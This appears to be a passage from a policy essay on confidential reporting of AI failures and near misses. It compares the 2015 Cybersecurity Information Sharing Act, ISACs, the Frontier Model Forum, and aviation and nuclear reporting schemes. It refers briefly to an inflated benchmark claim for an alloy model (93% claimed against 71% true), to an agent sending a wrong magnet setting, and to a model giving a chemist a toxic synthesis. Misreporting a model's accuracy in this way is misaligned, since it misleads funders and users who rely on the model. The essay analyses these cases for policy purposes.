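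In February 2026 an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that a draft memo was still circulating within the government and that there was no timetable. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) rather than a new group. IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has a stake in the decision, but companies may well be slow to trust a new group.

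AI companies can already report security problems to the government. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse created after the June 2026 order, accepts reports of software flaws, but Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the announcement did not identify its participants. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

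All these channels concern security. The accelerator agent's error involved no attacker and no flaw that an attacker had used, so it would probably fit none of them.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Companies that follow the rules of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 cannot be sued for sharing information about cyber threats with each other or the government, and competitors can exchange warnings without violating antitrust law. Before sharing information, companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The government may not release the information under the Freedom of Information Act or use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

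The Act covers signs of an attack, security weaknesses and methods of defeating security controls. A jailbreak might count as such a method, though Congress was thinking of computer networks when it wrote the definition. The alloy model's inflated score clearly falls outside the Act. The toxic synthesis probably does too, because the chemist obtained it without having to bypass a safeguard.

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. Its protections lapsed on 30 September 2025, returned in November, lapsed again on 30 January 2026 and returned four days later, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). After one more extension, they now run until 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the deadlock largely to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that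 any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other businesses want Congress to extend the Act to 2035 through the annual defence bill.

Information that companies shared while the Act was in force remains protected, but a company that finds a new threat during a lapse has to decide whether to share it without that protection. Its lawyers may need days to answer, which is too slow if an attacker needs only hours. Comparing how much companies shared before and during the lapses could show how much they depend on legal protection, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

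Industry groups insist that the protection matters. The government recently replaced a council where companies discussed threats to critical infrastructure, without keeping its liability protections. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health industry's information-sharing centre, responded that legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents (Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*). Weiss is well placed to know, but companies would ask for legal protection even if they didn't need it.

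### The case against confidentiality

Critics can accept that confidentiality produces more reports and still object to it. At Peach Bottom, it hid the plant's poor management from customers, neighbours and possibly shareholders. Similarly, a university scientist choosing between two AI models could not know that one developer had ignored twenty private warnings.

Users also remain exposed to a failure while experts discuss it. Airline passengers have a regulator that can ground an aircraft, but the scientists who rely on the alloy model have no equivalent. They could easily protect themselves if they knew the model's true accuracy.

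In a hypothetical example, a platform has 40 failures a year. If reports are public, staff report 10 failures, and public pressure gets nine of them repaired. If reports are confidential, staff report 30. The confidential system then leads to more repairs only if the recipients of the reports get at least ten, or a third, of those failures repaired. A conscientious recipient could easily do that, but a group of companies with no deadline and no outside oversight might not. The public would find it hard to tell which kind of recipient it had, because the repair rate would also be confidential.

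Members of the Frontier Model Forum may be learning a great deal from each other, but outsiders have only the forum's own statements as evidence. This is the main weakness of the forum's arrangement as an answer to the problem.

### What separates learning from concealment

The table compares what the public can see and who can insist on a repair.

| System | What the public can see | Who can insist on a repair |
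|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | The reports, without names | The FAA, using evidence it gathers itself |
| The nuclear institute | Very little | The NRC; other companies and the insurer can add pressure |
| The Frontier Model Forum | The kinds of information shared, but no cases | Nobody, as far as the published terms show |
| The 2015 Act | Some government warnings based on shared information | Nobody under the Act itself |

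NASA mainly hides who reported a failure, while the nuclear institute hides the failure as well. NASA's approach is usually better, because most people who could prevent the next accident need to learn from the failure but don't need to know who reported it. The nuclear system still has an advantage over the forum's, since a federal regulator inspects the same plants and can close them. Confidential reports work best as an addition to inspections and compulsory accident reports, which both industries kept.

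The protection also needs limits. NASA's system does not protect crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, so a pilot cannot escape responsibility for a crash by filing a report. If a reporting system for AI failures kept every kind of report confidential, companies could use it to hold evidence they did not want to discuss elsewhere.

The Department of Energy could copy the FAA by paying an outside body to receive reports of AI near misses. CAISI is a doubtful choice because it belongs to the department that withdrew Anthropic's models, and developers might fear the same treatment. NASA has experience running such a system and no obvious reason to punish an AI company. The outside body would send a warning to every laboratory on the platform within days and later publish a version without personal details.

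The reporting system could not remove company names, as NASA's does, because other laboratories need to know which agent sent the wrong magnet setting. With only two AI suppliers on the platform, everyone would guess the company anyway. The system could hide the operator's name and publish the agent's name and version. To reassure the company, the department could promise not to reject a milestone or end an agreement because of a confidential near-miss report, though it could still act on its own test results.

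The promise of confidentiality should not cover the alloy score. A company that knows its model scores 71 per cent but is about to claim payment for 93 per cent needs to correct the claim, and the department needs to know whose model it is to decide whether to pay.

Revealing the lesson of the toxic synthesis would be more dangerous than revealing the name, so this case needs the opposite treatment from the near miss. The forum's agreement suits it better than a public database would, because the agreement covers dangerous capabilities and limits how recipients may use the information. But the chemist's laboratory cannot use that channel directly. It would have to tell the first company, and the warning would reach the forum's other members only if that company belonged to the forum and chose to pass it on.
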